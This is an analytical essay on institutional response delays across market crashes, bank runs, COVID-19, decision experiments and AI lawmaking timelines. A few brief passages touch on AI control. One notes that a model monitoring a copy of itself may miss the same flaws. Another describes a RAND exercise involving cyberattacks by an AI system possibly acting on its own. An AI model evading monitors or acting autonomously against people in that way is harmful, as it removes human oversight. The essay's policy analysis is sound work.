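The engineering lesson that applies best to institutions is to assign each response to someone or something that can carry it out in time. This doesn't require exact equations if the difference in speed is large. In the voice-imitation example, the developer or the banks would need the duty and the power to act before the regulator did. If a worm spreads within hours, software has to cut off access, and people have to review the decision afterwards.

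Automatic trips therefore seem most suitable for narrow actions that are easy to reverse, such as suspending an account, disconnecting an AI agent or pausing a training run. The threshold has to be low enough that the action still works when it is triggered, as T2's disk showed, so there will be false alarms. A company can tolerate many of these if it loses only an hour of computing each time. But a government would have good reason to want a person to decide whether to shut down a model that hospitals depend on. Sarma and colleagues likewise doubt automatic policy responses more than technical safeguards.

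Stein's complaint about safety limits that exist only on paper also applies to AI. Blocking an agent's internet connection can keep it offline, as long as the block works, but a written policy alone can't. Different kinds of safeguard are safer than several copies of one. If a company uses a model to monitor another copy of the same model, both may miss the same problem, just as identical flight computers can share a design error. Ignalina's engineers reported a flaw, but nobody was required to act on the report. When a flaw is reported, someone needs to have the duty to correct it by a fixed date or to stop using the system until it is corrected.

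The hardest engineering lesson to apply to AI is refusing to run a process that nobody can control. A chemical company that abandons a dangerous process removes the danger at its own plant. An AI company that stops removes the risk from its own training runs and products, but other developers may still create the same capability. The engineering cases support slowing a process that moves too fast for its controls, but in each of them a single organisation could slow it.

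## How public institutions have handled fast crises

Public authorities usually have to change what thousands of companies or millions of people do, whereas a plant's owner can shut down one machine. Three crises in the United States show how quickly authorities can do this. Share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes on 6 May 2010, a run brought down Silicon Valley Bank in two days in March 2023, and COVID-19 cases doubled every few days in March 2020. The responses took from seconds to 14 years, and the same authority was often fast in one respect and slow in another.

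### The flash crash

American shares had been falling slowly all day on 6 May 2010, partly over worries about Greek debt, when the decline steepened shortly after 2:30 p.m. Mary Schapiro then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, Schapiro (2010) told senators that the Dow Jones index lost another 5.5% in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m. and regained nearly all of that in about a minute and a half. One share that had opened above $40 sold for a penny and closed above $40 again. It sold so low because automatic orders to sell at any price met placeholder bids of one cent, which nobody had expected to be the best on offer.

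Software stepped in during those minutes, when no official could have. At 2:45:28 p.m. the price of the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. According to testimony by CME Group, which runs the exchange where the contract trades, its system then halted trading for five seconds, and the price later rose by more than 40 points. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure eased after the pause and buyers returned. The timing makes it likely, though not certain, that the pause caused the recovery.

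During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the pause in trading covered only the futures contract, and individual shares kept trading at absurd prices until about 2:55 p.m. A halt for the whole stock market had existed since 1988, after the crash of the previous year, but its threshold was too high. It required a fall of 10%, and the Dow's largest fall that day was 9.16%.

That evening the exchanges undid some of the damage by agreeing to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels, which affected 326 securities. Someone who had sold at half the 2:40 p.m. price missed the cutoff and got nothing back, and traders whose purchases during the panic were cancelled lost the gains they had taken a risk to make.

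The SEC then worked quickly on a rule for individual shares. Schapiro met the heads of the exchanges on Monday 10 May, and the exchanges filed their proposals the following week. The SEC (2010) approved them on 10 June and expected the exchanges to start as early as the next day. If a share moved 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. The information delay was therefore minutes, the decision delay was 35 days, and the implementation delay was perhaps a day. The rule first covered the shares in the S&P 500, and in September the SEC extended it to about twice as many.

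The SEC approved the pause rule before regulators knew what had caused the crash. They published their final findings on 30 September, 112 days after the approval, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They could act before knowing the cause because a pause gives buyers time to return, whatever drove them away.

Acting quickly had drawbacks, and the SEC kept adjusting these safeguards for years. In 2012 it approved lowering the threshold for the market-wide halt to 7%, and that halt stopped trading four times in March 2020. On 24 August 2015 a successor to the rule for individual shares halted trading 1,278 times, which made it harder for traders to price funds that held the affected shares. Introducing the first version as a six-month trial was sensible, because nobody could know beforehand how the halts would interact.

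### The audit trail

Investigators took nearly five months to explain 20 minutes of trading. More than 17 million share trades took place between 2 and 3 p.m., and the exchanges kept records in different ways. Schapiro told senators that compiling the data to identify large traders often took weeks or longer. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also blames the delay largely on missing tools and data.

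The remedy was a consolidated audit trail, a single database of every order and trade. SEC staff had started work on it in the summer of 2009, before the crash. The later dates come from the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), IFLR's *PRIMER* and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator.

| Date | Step | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2010 | SEC proposes the rule | 20 days |
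| 18 July 2012 | SEC adopts it and tells the exchanges to write a joint plan | 2 years 2 months |
| 15 November 2016 | SEC approves the plan | 6 years 6 months |
| 22 June 2020 | Brokers begin to report | 10 years 1 month |
| 31 May 2024 | Deadline for full reporting of the customers behind the trades | 14 years |

Most of this time passed after the SEC adopted the rule. The competing exchanges had to design, own and pay for the database together, and in 2019 they replaced the company they had chosen to build it. The SEC has since concluded that joint ownership, now spread across 29 bodies, made the system hard to run, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take control of it.

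The system's cost also grew. The SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Exemptive Relief* (2025) compares the agency's 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year with an initial 2025 budget of more than $248 million. To save $2–3 million a year, the SEC let the operator deliver fully linked records after five trading days instead of provisionally linked ones by the next trading day. Regulators can still ask for faster processing after a major market event. But the change relaxed part of a system meant to shorten the information delay, after memory of the crash had faded and while the costs continued.

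### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales and a plan to raise new capital. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. In 2008, customers had withdrawn about $17 billion over ten days from Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail.

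California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday morning. On Sunday evening the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guaranteed all of its deposits, and on Monday morning customers could use their money again. Officials learned of the problem within a few hours, and took about a day to decide to close the bank and three days to guarantee the deposits.

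The authorities already had the legal power and the money they needed. Deposit insurance normally covers up to $250,000 per customer, and about 94% of the bank's deposits were above that limit. But a 1991 law let the authorities cover deposits above it when a failure threatened the wider financial system, if the Treasury secretary and two-thirds of the boards of both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve agreed. The FDIC's insurance fund held more than $100 billion.

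Regulators acted fast enough to protect Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, but not to save the bank. For a century, the Federal Reserve has lent to solvent banks that run short of cash, but a bank must first pledge assets as security. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged too little and had not tested the borrowing procedure in 2022, so the Fed's lending could not help when the bank needed cash within hours.

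The authorities had much longer to deal with the underlying weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021. A Federal Reserve review (2023) found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew and had done too little about those they identified. In August 2022, supervisors began drafting an informal agreement to make the bank fix its risk management, and they had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. By then the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks, according to RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

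Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the power to act and already knew about many of its weaknesses. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Federal Reserve report faults Silicon Valley Bank executives* (2023) says the review found that supervisors were reluctant to be hard on managers even as problems grew. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023) reports that the FDIC had too few staff and blamed this for its slow response at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend.

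These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Similar banks had about ten open warnings each, and most of those banks survived. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's own head of supervision, also led the review and used it to call for stricter rules. But an institution has little reason to exaggerate its own failings, and the unfinished agreement is documented.

### COVID-19 in spring 2020

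A laboratory confirmed the first American case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020, and the federal government declared a public health emergency on 31 January, but it could not tell how far the virus had spread. The test kits the national public health agency sent out in early February had a faulty component, and until 29 February federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests. Officials learned of the first case with no known source on 26 February and of the first death three days later. In April, tests on stored tissue showed that a woman in California had died of the disease on 6 February.

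Once officials knew the virus was spreading, they took about three weeks to impose strict measures. The president declared a national emergency on 13 March, and on 19 March California became the first state to order all residents to stay at home, using emergency powers the governor already had. The order came 59 days after the first confirmed case and 22 days after the first case of unknown origin.

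Three weeks was a long time given how fast the disease was spreading. Mark Lurie and colleagues estimated that reported cases in American states doubled every 2.7 days before the stay-at-home orders. Lorenzo Pellis and colleagues found a doubling time of about three days in Europe, while most early research had put it at five to seven days. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, so even correct figures may have looked less alarming than they were.

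Pellis and colleagues also found that distancing typically took at least nine days to show up in the figures, long enough for cases to grow eightfold. This was a delay in information rather than implementation. People changed their behaviour when a measure began, but officials making the next decision had to wait to learn whether they had done enough. When cases double every three days, a policy that removes infections in proportion to an earlier count can control the outbreak only if that count is no more than about 4.3 days old. Stay-at-home orders could work despite a delay twice as long because they reduced the growth rate itself.

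Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated what earlier action would have achieved. Their model of the epidemic covered every American county and travel between counties. They fitted it to reported cases and deaths to infer how far transmission fell in each county after 15 March, then reran it with the same reductions one or two weeks earlier. The version of the study they posted in May 2020 gave these results.

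| Start of the measures | Deaths avoided by 3 May 2020 | Share of reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | about 36,000 | 55% (95% interval 46–62%) |
| Two weeks earlier | about 54,000 | 83% |

If infections had really doubled every three days, starting one week earlier would have reduced them by about 80%. The model's figure is lower, probably in part because testing was expanding, which made reported cases grow faster than infections.

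The calculation assumes that people would have complied just as well on 8 March, when the country knew of about 20 deaths, as they did a week later. That is doubtful, since most people who stayed away from shops and other businesses did so by choice, probably largely because of what they had seen in the news. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile-phone records to show that visits fell by 60%, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. Pei and colleagues also call their assumptions idealised and point out that uncertainty, economic worries and logistics slow real decisions.

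The comparison also ends on 3 May. Some of the people who would have survived until then might have caught the virus later, although later patients benefited from better treatment and eventually from vaccines. The model is good evidence that a week mattered a great deal while infections were growing fast, but the exact number of lives saved depends on a public reaction that nobody observed.

### Existing powers and new systems

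These responses suggest that institutions act within days if they already have the legal power, the money and a clear signal, but take years if they have to create any of these.

| Response | What already existed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in futures trading | Automatic trigger | Seconds |
| Guarantee of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits | Legal power, insurance fund, obvious run | 3 days |
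| Emergency spending on COVID-19 | Obvious emergency, but no law or budget | 2 weeks |
| Circuit breakers for single shares | Power to approve exchange rules, obvious crash | 5 weeks |
| First statewide stay-at-home order | Legal power, but too few tests | 8 weeks after the first confirmed case |
| Agreement with Silicon Valley Bank on its weaknesses | Legal power and written warnings, but no emergency | Unfinished after 7 months |
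| Audit trail | Obvious need, but no shared database | 10 years to the first broker reports |

The first half of this pattern holds only when all three conditions are met. The Federal Reserve had powers over Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, but it did not act quickly when the signal was a list of warnings. After customers withdrew $42 billion, it helped arrange a guarantee within three days.

In March 2020, the US Congress approved about $2.2 trillion in emergency spending two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over COVID-19. This shows that legislators can provide money and powers quickly if they agree that they face a disaster. How quickly households were paid then depended on existing systems. People whose bank details the tax authorities already held began to receive money in mid-April, while others waited weeks longer for a cheque.

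The SEC's two responses to the flash crash are the closest comparison, because the same agency was responding to the same signal. The SEC took five weeks to approve a rule that exchanges could carry out with their existing systems, but more than ten years to get brokers reporting to a new database. The need to build something explains only part of the difference, because the database was also more expensive and the companies paying for it had more reason to resist. Seven responses in three crises are too few to separate these causes, but they support the narrower finding that once people see an emergency, they decide faster if they already have the power to act.

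### Hidden and gradual problems

A fair objection is that all three crises were visible shocks. Traders could see share prices on their screens, the bank could count withdrawals by the hour, and hospitals filled with patients. A new AI capability may produce no such signal, and a gradual change, such as the faster progress at Anthropic, has no particular day on which officials must respond.

In each crisis, the response was slowest while the problem was hard to see. The virus spread through February without enough tests to find it, and the bank's weaknesses stayed uncorrected while its customers were calm. Quick action after a shock is therefore weak evidence that governments will act quickly on a dangerous AI capability that has not yet hurt anyone. It is better evidence that they will respond quickly to AI incidents with immediate, obvious victims.

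A list of famous crises can also make institutions look less successful than they are, because it leaves out many of the crises they prevented. If supervisors persuade a bank to reduce its risks in time, nothing happens and few people hear of it, and nobody knows how many such successes there are.

The powers that worked so quickly were created after earlier disasters. The market-wide trading halt followed the crash of 1987, and the law behind the deposit guarantee came after a wave of bank failures in the 1980s. AI regulators have had fewer disasters to learn from, and waiting for one before giving them new powers would mean accepting the harm it causes.

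A 1991 US banking law set triggers for slow deterioration by requiring regulators to restrict a bank once its capital falls below fixed ratios. Silicon Valley Bank stayed above those ratios until the run because its reported capital left out losses on bonds it had not sold. A trigger for gradual improvements in AI would have the same weakness if it relied on a test that missed a dangerous ability.

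## How people handle delay in experiments, exercises and surveys

In a real crisis, many things besides delay affect how well officials respond, including the law, the budget and the next election. Laboratory experiments can exclude most of these, so they are better at isolating how delay affects people's decisions. But most participants are students playing simple games. Exercises with officials and surveys of experts come closer to AI policy, though they are weaker evidence about causes.

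### The beer game

In the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Customers buy from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, and so on up the chain. An order takes at least three weeks of game time to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes but can't deliver costs $1. The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

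The best-known analysis is Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), which appeared in a journal in 1989. Customers bought four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5 onward, but every team still produced a large swing. Stocks ran out, players raised their orders, and the average backlog peaked at 35 cases between weeks 20 and 25. A glut followed about five weeks later. Breweries' orders reached 32 cases a week on average, four times what customers were buying. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple, well-tuned ordering rule that used no more information than the players had.

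Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players but kept only 11 games, with 44 players, because the others contained bookkeeping errors. The players were MIT students and business executives. Games with the largest swings were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the true cost ratio may be somewhat higher than ten.

To find the cause, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's weekly orders:

expected demand + *b*(*S*′ − *S* − *wP*).

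Here *S* is the player's stock, *S*′ the target, *P* the number of cases ordered but not yet delivered, and *b* the gain. The weight *w* is the share of undelivered cases that the player takes into account. On average, the rule explained 71% of the variation in orders. The best value of *w* is 1, but the players averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 took more than two-thirds of their undelivered cases into account.

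Suppose a shop is 12 cases short and orders 12 extra every week until the first delivery arrives three weeks later. It ends up with 24 cases too many. One brewery player made nearly the same mistake. The player ignored undelivered orders and ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall each week. The player's orders rose to 50 cases a week, although the distributor never ordered more than about 20. Another brewery player, who faced even larger orders from the distributor, counted undelivered orders and ordered only about a third of the remaining shortfall each week. That player's orders swung less than the distributor's.

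After the game, Sterman asked the players to draw what customers had ordered. Most drew a steep rise and then a fall, blaming customers for a swing that the players had created. Many thought better forecasts would have helped, but even a perfect forecast doesn't stop players from reordering beer that is already on its way.

For a regulator, the equivalent of undelivered orders is rules it has issued but companies have not yet carried out. If the harm continues in the meantime, the regulator may decide that the rules are too weak and tighten them. Few officials would forget a law they had just passed, but after an AI incident, several regulators, parliaments and companies may prepare responses without knowing about one another's. This version of the mistake seems more realistic, though the game doesn't test it. Sterman makes a similar point about real firms, whose managers know what they have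 ordered but often not what their competitors have ordered.

### Changing the length of the delay

Every team in the beer game faced the same basic delays, so researchers can't tell from the game how much of the damage came from delay and how much from the ban on talking. They have to vary the delay to find out.

*A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), an early experiment, found that the length of a delay made no difference to performance. Participants adjusted production to keep an inventory on target, and their production also changed sales, either immediately or two or four periods later. They did worse when this side effect was stronger. Only nine people finished, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of delay. The delay also applied only to the side effect, while changes to production took effect at once.

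Özgün and Barlas (2012), in *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, delayed production itself in a 40-day game. Eight of their 24 participants, all engineering students, played versions with delays of 2 to 11 days. Özgün and Barlas calculated the best possible result for each delay and subtracted the deviation that no player could have avoided. Longer delays still made the scores worse, while stronger feedback did not. Delay therefore made some deviation unavoidable and also led players to add more that they could have avoided.

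*Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) found that longer delays and stronger feedback both lowered performance in an inventory task. The experiments' results on feedback conflict, but delay lowered performance in both of the later ones.

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delay in a task that more closely resembles a fast-growing hazard. Participants played a fire chief who received reports on spreading forest fires and sent out crews. More forest burned when the reports arrived late. Participants could have compensated by letting the crews act on their own observations, but they generally didn't delegate more when the delay was longer. For AI, this suggests that a central authority may not hand over decisions to a faster body merely because its own information is old, so someone has to assign that power beforehand.

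Practice helps people handle delay, but it may not remove the problem. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1993), participants improved on average as they repeatedly managed a simulated market, but complex feedback harmed experienced participants' performance as much as beginners'. Özgün and Barlas also found that repetition improved scores. Their participants each played 11 games after a practice round, whereas a parliament may regulate a new technology only once.

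Learning from experience also depends on knowing how long the delay is. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, simulated four methods of learning from experience, some more rational than others. All four found the best way to divide resources when given the correct delay. When given the wrong one, they learned much more slowly, and many runs settled on a poor choice or never settled. The study didn't test people, but government officials could make a similar mistake. If they expect a rule to reduce fraud within three months and it takes a year to work, they may abandon it as a failure.

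### Underestimating growth

People overreacted in the beer game, but they are more likely to underreact when a quantity grows exponentially, because they underestimate how large it will become.

In the classic study, "Misperception of exponential growth" (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, presented as yearly readings of a pollution index. Each number is about 2.7 times the last, so after five more years the index would be about 22,000. In some versions of the task, two-thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growth processes improved the estimates.

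In three studies of American adults in late March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that participants tended to think of coronavirus cases as growing by a constant amount, and that conservatives did so more than liberals. In the second and third studies, instructions to avoid this mistake raised participants' estimates of the virus's growth and increased their support for social distancing.

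The two findings are compatible because instructions can raise an estimate without making it accurate, and the Americans in 2020 were hearing about a danger that was already in the news. The later result matters more for policy because it links the misperception to support for a measure, though people who express support in a questionnaire may not stay at home.

When a quantity doubles every four months, a forecast that assumes constant increases soon falls far short. Suppose the quantity rises from 1 to 2 between January and May. Someone who expects the same increase every four months would predict 5 for the following May, but the correct figure is 16. This mistake may help explain why forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, although they may also have misjudged what the next models would be able to do.

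Outside the laboratory, a low estimate can be reasonable because real growth eventually slows. An official who doubts that AI capabilities will keep doubling every few months may have good reasons. The bias is a problem when the official accepts the doubling time but prepares for far less growth than it implies.

### Exercises with officials

In tabletop exercises, people with relevant experience decide what to do in a fictional crisis. Teams in Intelligence Rising, a game about competition in AI, play governments and technology companies over several turns. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described in 2024 what its facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Players often raced to develop AI. They also reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep robust, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the direction of play.

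RAND's exercises resemble a meeting of the US president's national security advisers. In a scenario called Robot Insurgency, the players faced deadly cyberattacks without knowing who was behind them. Their response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign government or an AI system acting on its own, because a threat that might deter a government would not work on an AI system. The uncertainty therefore affected what the players decided as well as how quickly they decided it.

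Neither exercise measures how fast a government would act in a real crisis. The organisers set the information delay by deciding when the players learn of the crisis, and the players' orders usually take effect on the next turn, which removes most of the implementation delay. That leaves mainly the decision delay, which is artificially short because the decision-makers are already in one room with nothing else to do. In the three American crises, officials were slowest while the problem was hard to see, so an exercise that begins with an obvious emergency tests them when they are likely to be fastest.

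The patterns in Intelligence Rising also come from facilitators' experience, and all 43 games share much of the same design. If the rules reward a lead in AI, players will tend to race. No comparison group played without that incentive, so the games can't show how much of the racing came from the players' own judgement.

Exercises can reveal missing preparations. If the players ask who may order a company to disconnect its model and nobody knows, the government can settle the question before a real emergency. Silicon Valley Bank might have benefited from a similar rehearsal, since it had not tested its emergency borrowing in the year before it failed. An organiser could also turn an exercise into an experiment by giving a randomly chosen half of the teams a response agreed in advance and comparing how long each half takes to act.

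### What experts and lawmakers believe

A Delphi survey questions a panel of experts in several rounds. The usual aim is agreement, but a policy Delphi also tries to bring out disagreements. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues held a two-round policy Delphi on European AI governance in mid-2024. They invited 203 people, and 29 took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and only one answered the second.

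In the first round, 81% of the panel thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. Nobody thought it unlikely. The panel was much less sure whether the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act would stay suitable as AI changed. About a third thought so, a quarter did not, and 43% chose the middle answer.

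Ojanen and colleagues also asked what would keep the Act up to date.

| Factor | Share rating it somewhat or very important |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for enforcement | 84% |
| Updating the rules through secondary legislation | 78% |
| A definition of AI not tied to one technology | 61% |
| The risk-based approach | 61% |
| Standards developed with industry | 55% |
| National test environments for new products | 50% |

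The panel ranked what authorities do after passing a law above most features of the law's design. Only 18 people answered this question, so the gap between the top and bottom rows is about six people, and the smaller gaps mean little.

The panel isn't representative, since only one in seven invited people took part, and those most worried about regulation may have been keener to answer. The item about AI outpacing governments combined a claim about speed with a claim about gaps, and didn't cover whether the gaps would cause harm. One respondent rejected its premise, arguing that laws set out a society's values and new technology has to adapt to them. Another noted that many people still considered the AI Act rushed and premature, even though it had taken years to draft.

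Two years later, Satariano and Kang reported similar worries for the New York Times in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*. More than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts suggested that the gap between policymaking and technology was among the widest ever, according to the version in The Indian Express. Darren Jones, a British member of parliament who had worked on technology policy in government, told the reporters that governments plan in years, not weeks or months.

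The most useful interview describes a delay in the US Congress. In April 2026 the congresswoman Lori Trahan read Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public. During votes that day, she approached Jay Obernolte, a Republican colleague with a master's degree in AI, and they quickly drafted a bill to require safety tests. Five months later it had not come to a vote. Some members wanted to wait until after the November elections, others didn't want to restrict an industry the president wanted to keep unregulated, and companies lobbied hard.

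Trahan's information delay was therefore short, and she had no trouble seeing the danger. Congress was slow because its members disagreed and had other priorities, and teaching them about exponential growth would not have changed that. India, Japan, Australia, Canada and Kenya had chosen light rules or a wait-and-see approach. The phrase "left behind" covers both governments that deliberately wait for better evidence and governments that want to act but can't, although the two are slow in different senses.

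Newspaper interviews have no fixed questions and no count of who agreed with what, and reporters tend to look for people with strong views. The story of Trahan's bill is better evidence than the general claim about the gap because others can check the bill's dates and votes.

### Where the evidence agrees

Of these sources, only the experiments can show that delay itself makes decisions worse, because researchers changed little besides the delay. But their participants had one clear goal and full control over one quantity. Officials in an exercise have to weigh several goals, and lawmakers also have to persuade people who want something else. The experimental results probably apply best to a small team, such as a company's security staff, with authority over a measurable harm, and least well to a parliament.

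The sources agree most closely about the period between a decision and its effect. Beer game players lost track of orders that had not arrived, and the Delphi panel rated enforcement resources above all other factors. In the New York Times report, Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the AI Act who left the European Commission in 2024, said its supporters' "goal was to pass the law and think about implementation later." The Commission office responsible for carrying out many of the rules had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. The players misjudged a delay and the Commission was short of staff, but in both cases people gave too little attention to the implementation delay.

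The beer game is also a reason to be cautious about the surveys. Its players sincerely blamed customers for a problem caused mostly by their own orders. Experts and lawmakers who say that AI moves too fast could be making the same mistake, blaming the technology for a shortage of staff or votes. They have better grounds than the players did, because METR and others have measured rapid growth in what AI models can do. But those measurements don't explain why a bill drafted soon after the warning went five months without a vote, and Trahan blamed her colleagues' lack of urgency.

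## How long AI laws have taken

While Trahan's bill waited for a vote, other legislatures and agencies finished AI laws. The table tracks each law from the first clear signal, the point by which officials could hardly have missed the problem. For laws on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, the signal is ChatGPT's release. For the EU's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, it is the European Commission's white paper setting out the idea. For the US Take It Down Act, on intimate images published without consent, it is the first press reports of AI-generated pornography showing real people.

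The proposal date is the day the relevant rules first appeared in a bill or draft, even if that bill or draft already existed without them. The numbers in brackets are months since the previous step.

| Law | First clear signal | Proposal | Adoption | Duties apply | Enforcement starts | Months in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 30 Nov 2022 | 14 Jun 2023 (6) | 21 May 2024 (11) | 2 Aug 2025 (14) | 2 Aug 2026 (12) | 44 |
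| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 19 Feb 2020 | 21 Apr 2021 (14) | 21 May 2024 (37) | 2 Dec 2027 (42) | 2 Dec 2027 (0) | 93 |
| China's generative AI measures | 30 Nov 2022 | 11 Apr 2023 (4) | 10 Jul 2023 (3) | 15 Aug 2023 (1) | 15 Aug 2023 (0) | 8 |
| US Take It Down Act, platforms' duties | Dec 2017 | 18 Jun 2024 (78) | 19 May 2025 (11) | 19 May 2026 (12) | 19 May 2026 (0) | 101 |
| California SB 1047 | 30 Nov 2022 | 7 Feb 2024 (14) | Veto on 29 Sep 2024 (8) | – | – | – |
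| California SB 53 | 30 Nov 2022 | 9 Jul 2025 (31) | 29 Sep 2025 (3) | 1 Jan 2026 (3) | 1 Jan 2026 (0) | 37 |
| New York RAISE Act | 30 Nov 2022 | Mar 2025 (27) | 27 Mar 2026 (13) | 1 Jan 2027 (9) | 1 Jan 2027 (0) | 49 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 30 Nov 2022 | 2025–26 session | By Oct 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 | 49 |
| UK frontier AI law | 30 Nov 2022 | No bill | – | – | – | 48 so far |

The decision delay runs from the signal to adoption, and the implementation delay runs from adoption to enforcement. The table omits the information delay because it ends at the signal. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The dates in 2027 are scheduled.

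The totals are less reliable than the intervals between official dates, because each total depends on which event is chosen as the signal. Senator Ted Cruz took up the Take It Down Act after an autumn 2023 case in Texas in which a boy made fake nude pictures of his classmates. Counted from that case, the Act took about 31 months instead of 101.

A law that took a long time did not necessarily come too late. SB 53 took 37 months, which may have been soon enough, because the kind of AI catastrophe it is meant to prevent has not yet happened. The Take It Down Act, by contrast, came years too late for women whose faces appeared in fake pornography in 2018.

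### Where the time went

Once a text existed, most of these lawmakers adopted it within about a year. In the American cases, more time passed before anyone proposed the version that became law.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener announced the amendments that put the group's recommendations into SB 53, and Newsom signed the bill less than three months later. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

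Most of SB 1047's duties would have begun in January 2025, so the veto delayed regulation by a year. It also led to a milder law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. But Anthropic, one of the companies the milder law regulates, supported it. Whether California lost by waiting depends on how well the stricter bill would have worked, which nobody can now observe.

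New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after the bill's introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, more than nine months after the vote, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

China was fastest because its internet regulator and six other agencies could issue the measures under existing laws on data and cybersecurity, without a legislative vote. The regulator already had rules for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic images and voices. In response to comments on the draft, officials dropped its fixed fines and exempted models that companies don't offer to the public. Rules made quickly don't necessarily address safety, and these also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Companies and citizens in China have few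 ways to block a measure they dislike, which saves time, but a democracy would not accept such limits.

The Take It Down Act also moved quickly once its sponsors introduced it. It was narrow, the people it protected were easy to identify, and no large industry fought it. Civil-liberties groups warned that people would abuse its removal procedure, but the House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2.

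Lawmakers can save time by adding a new rule to a bill already under consideration, as California did with SB 53 and the EU did with the AI Act. Reuel and Undheim (2024) recount in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that the Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by the risk of each use, which left no category for models with many uses. Negotiators added a clause for such models halfway through the talks. Reuel and Undheim point out that this was possible only because negotiations were still under way, and that an Act passed earlier might have been largely ineffective for these models. The EU would then have needed a second law to cover them.

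Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, undress women in photographs. EU lawmakers were already amending the AI Act for other reasons, and they added a ban on AI systems that generate such images. The ban took effect on 2 December, about 11 months after the scandal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft that day.

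### From ChatGPT to enforcement in the EU

The Commission could not enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models until 44 months after ChatGPT's release. The information delay was close to zero, since officials could read about ChatGPT in the newspapers and try it themselves.

The decision delay for the EU's AI Act was about 18 months. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the main points in December 2023, after 12 months. Legal review, translation and the final votes took another five months.

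The implementation delay was about 26 months, or 60% of the total. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but developers of general-purpose models had a year before their duties applied. During that year, the Commission's new AI Office had experts draft a code of practice explaining how developers can comply. They finished it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. The Commission had no power to enforce those duties for another year.

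That last year accounts for much of the result. If developers complied as soon as their duties applied, the rules took effect after 32 months, and deciding on them took slightly longer than implementing them. Many developers probably changed something in August 2025, because OpenAI, Anthropic and others had signed the code. Developers of models that were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

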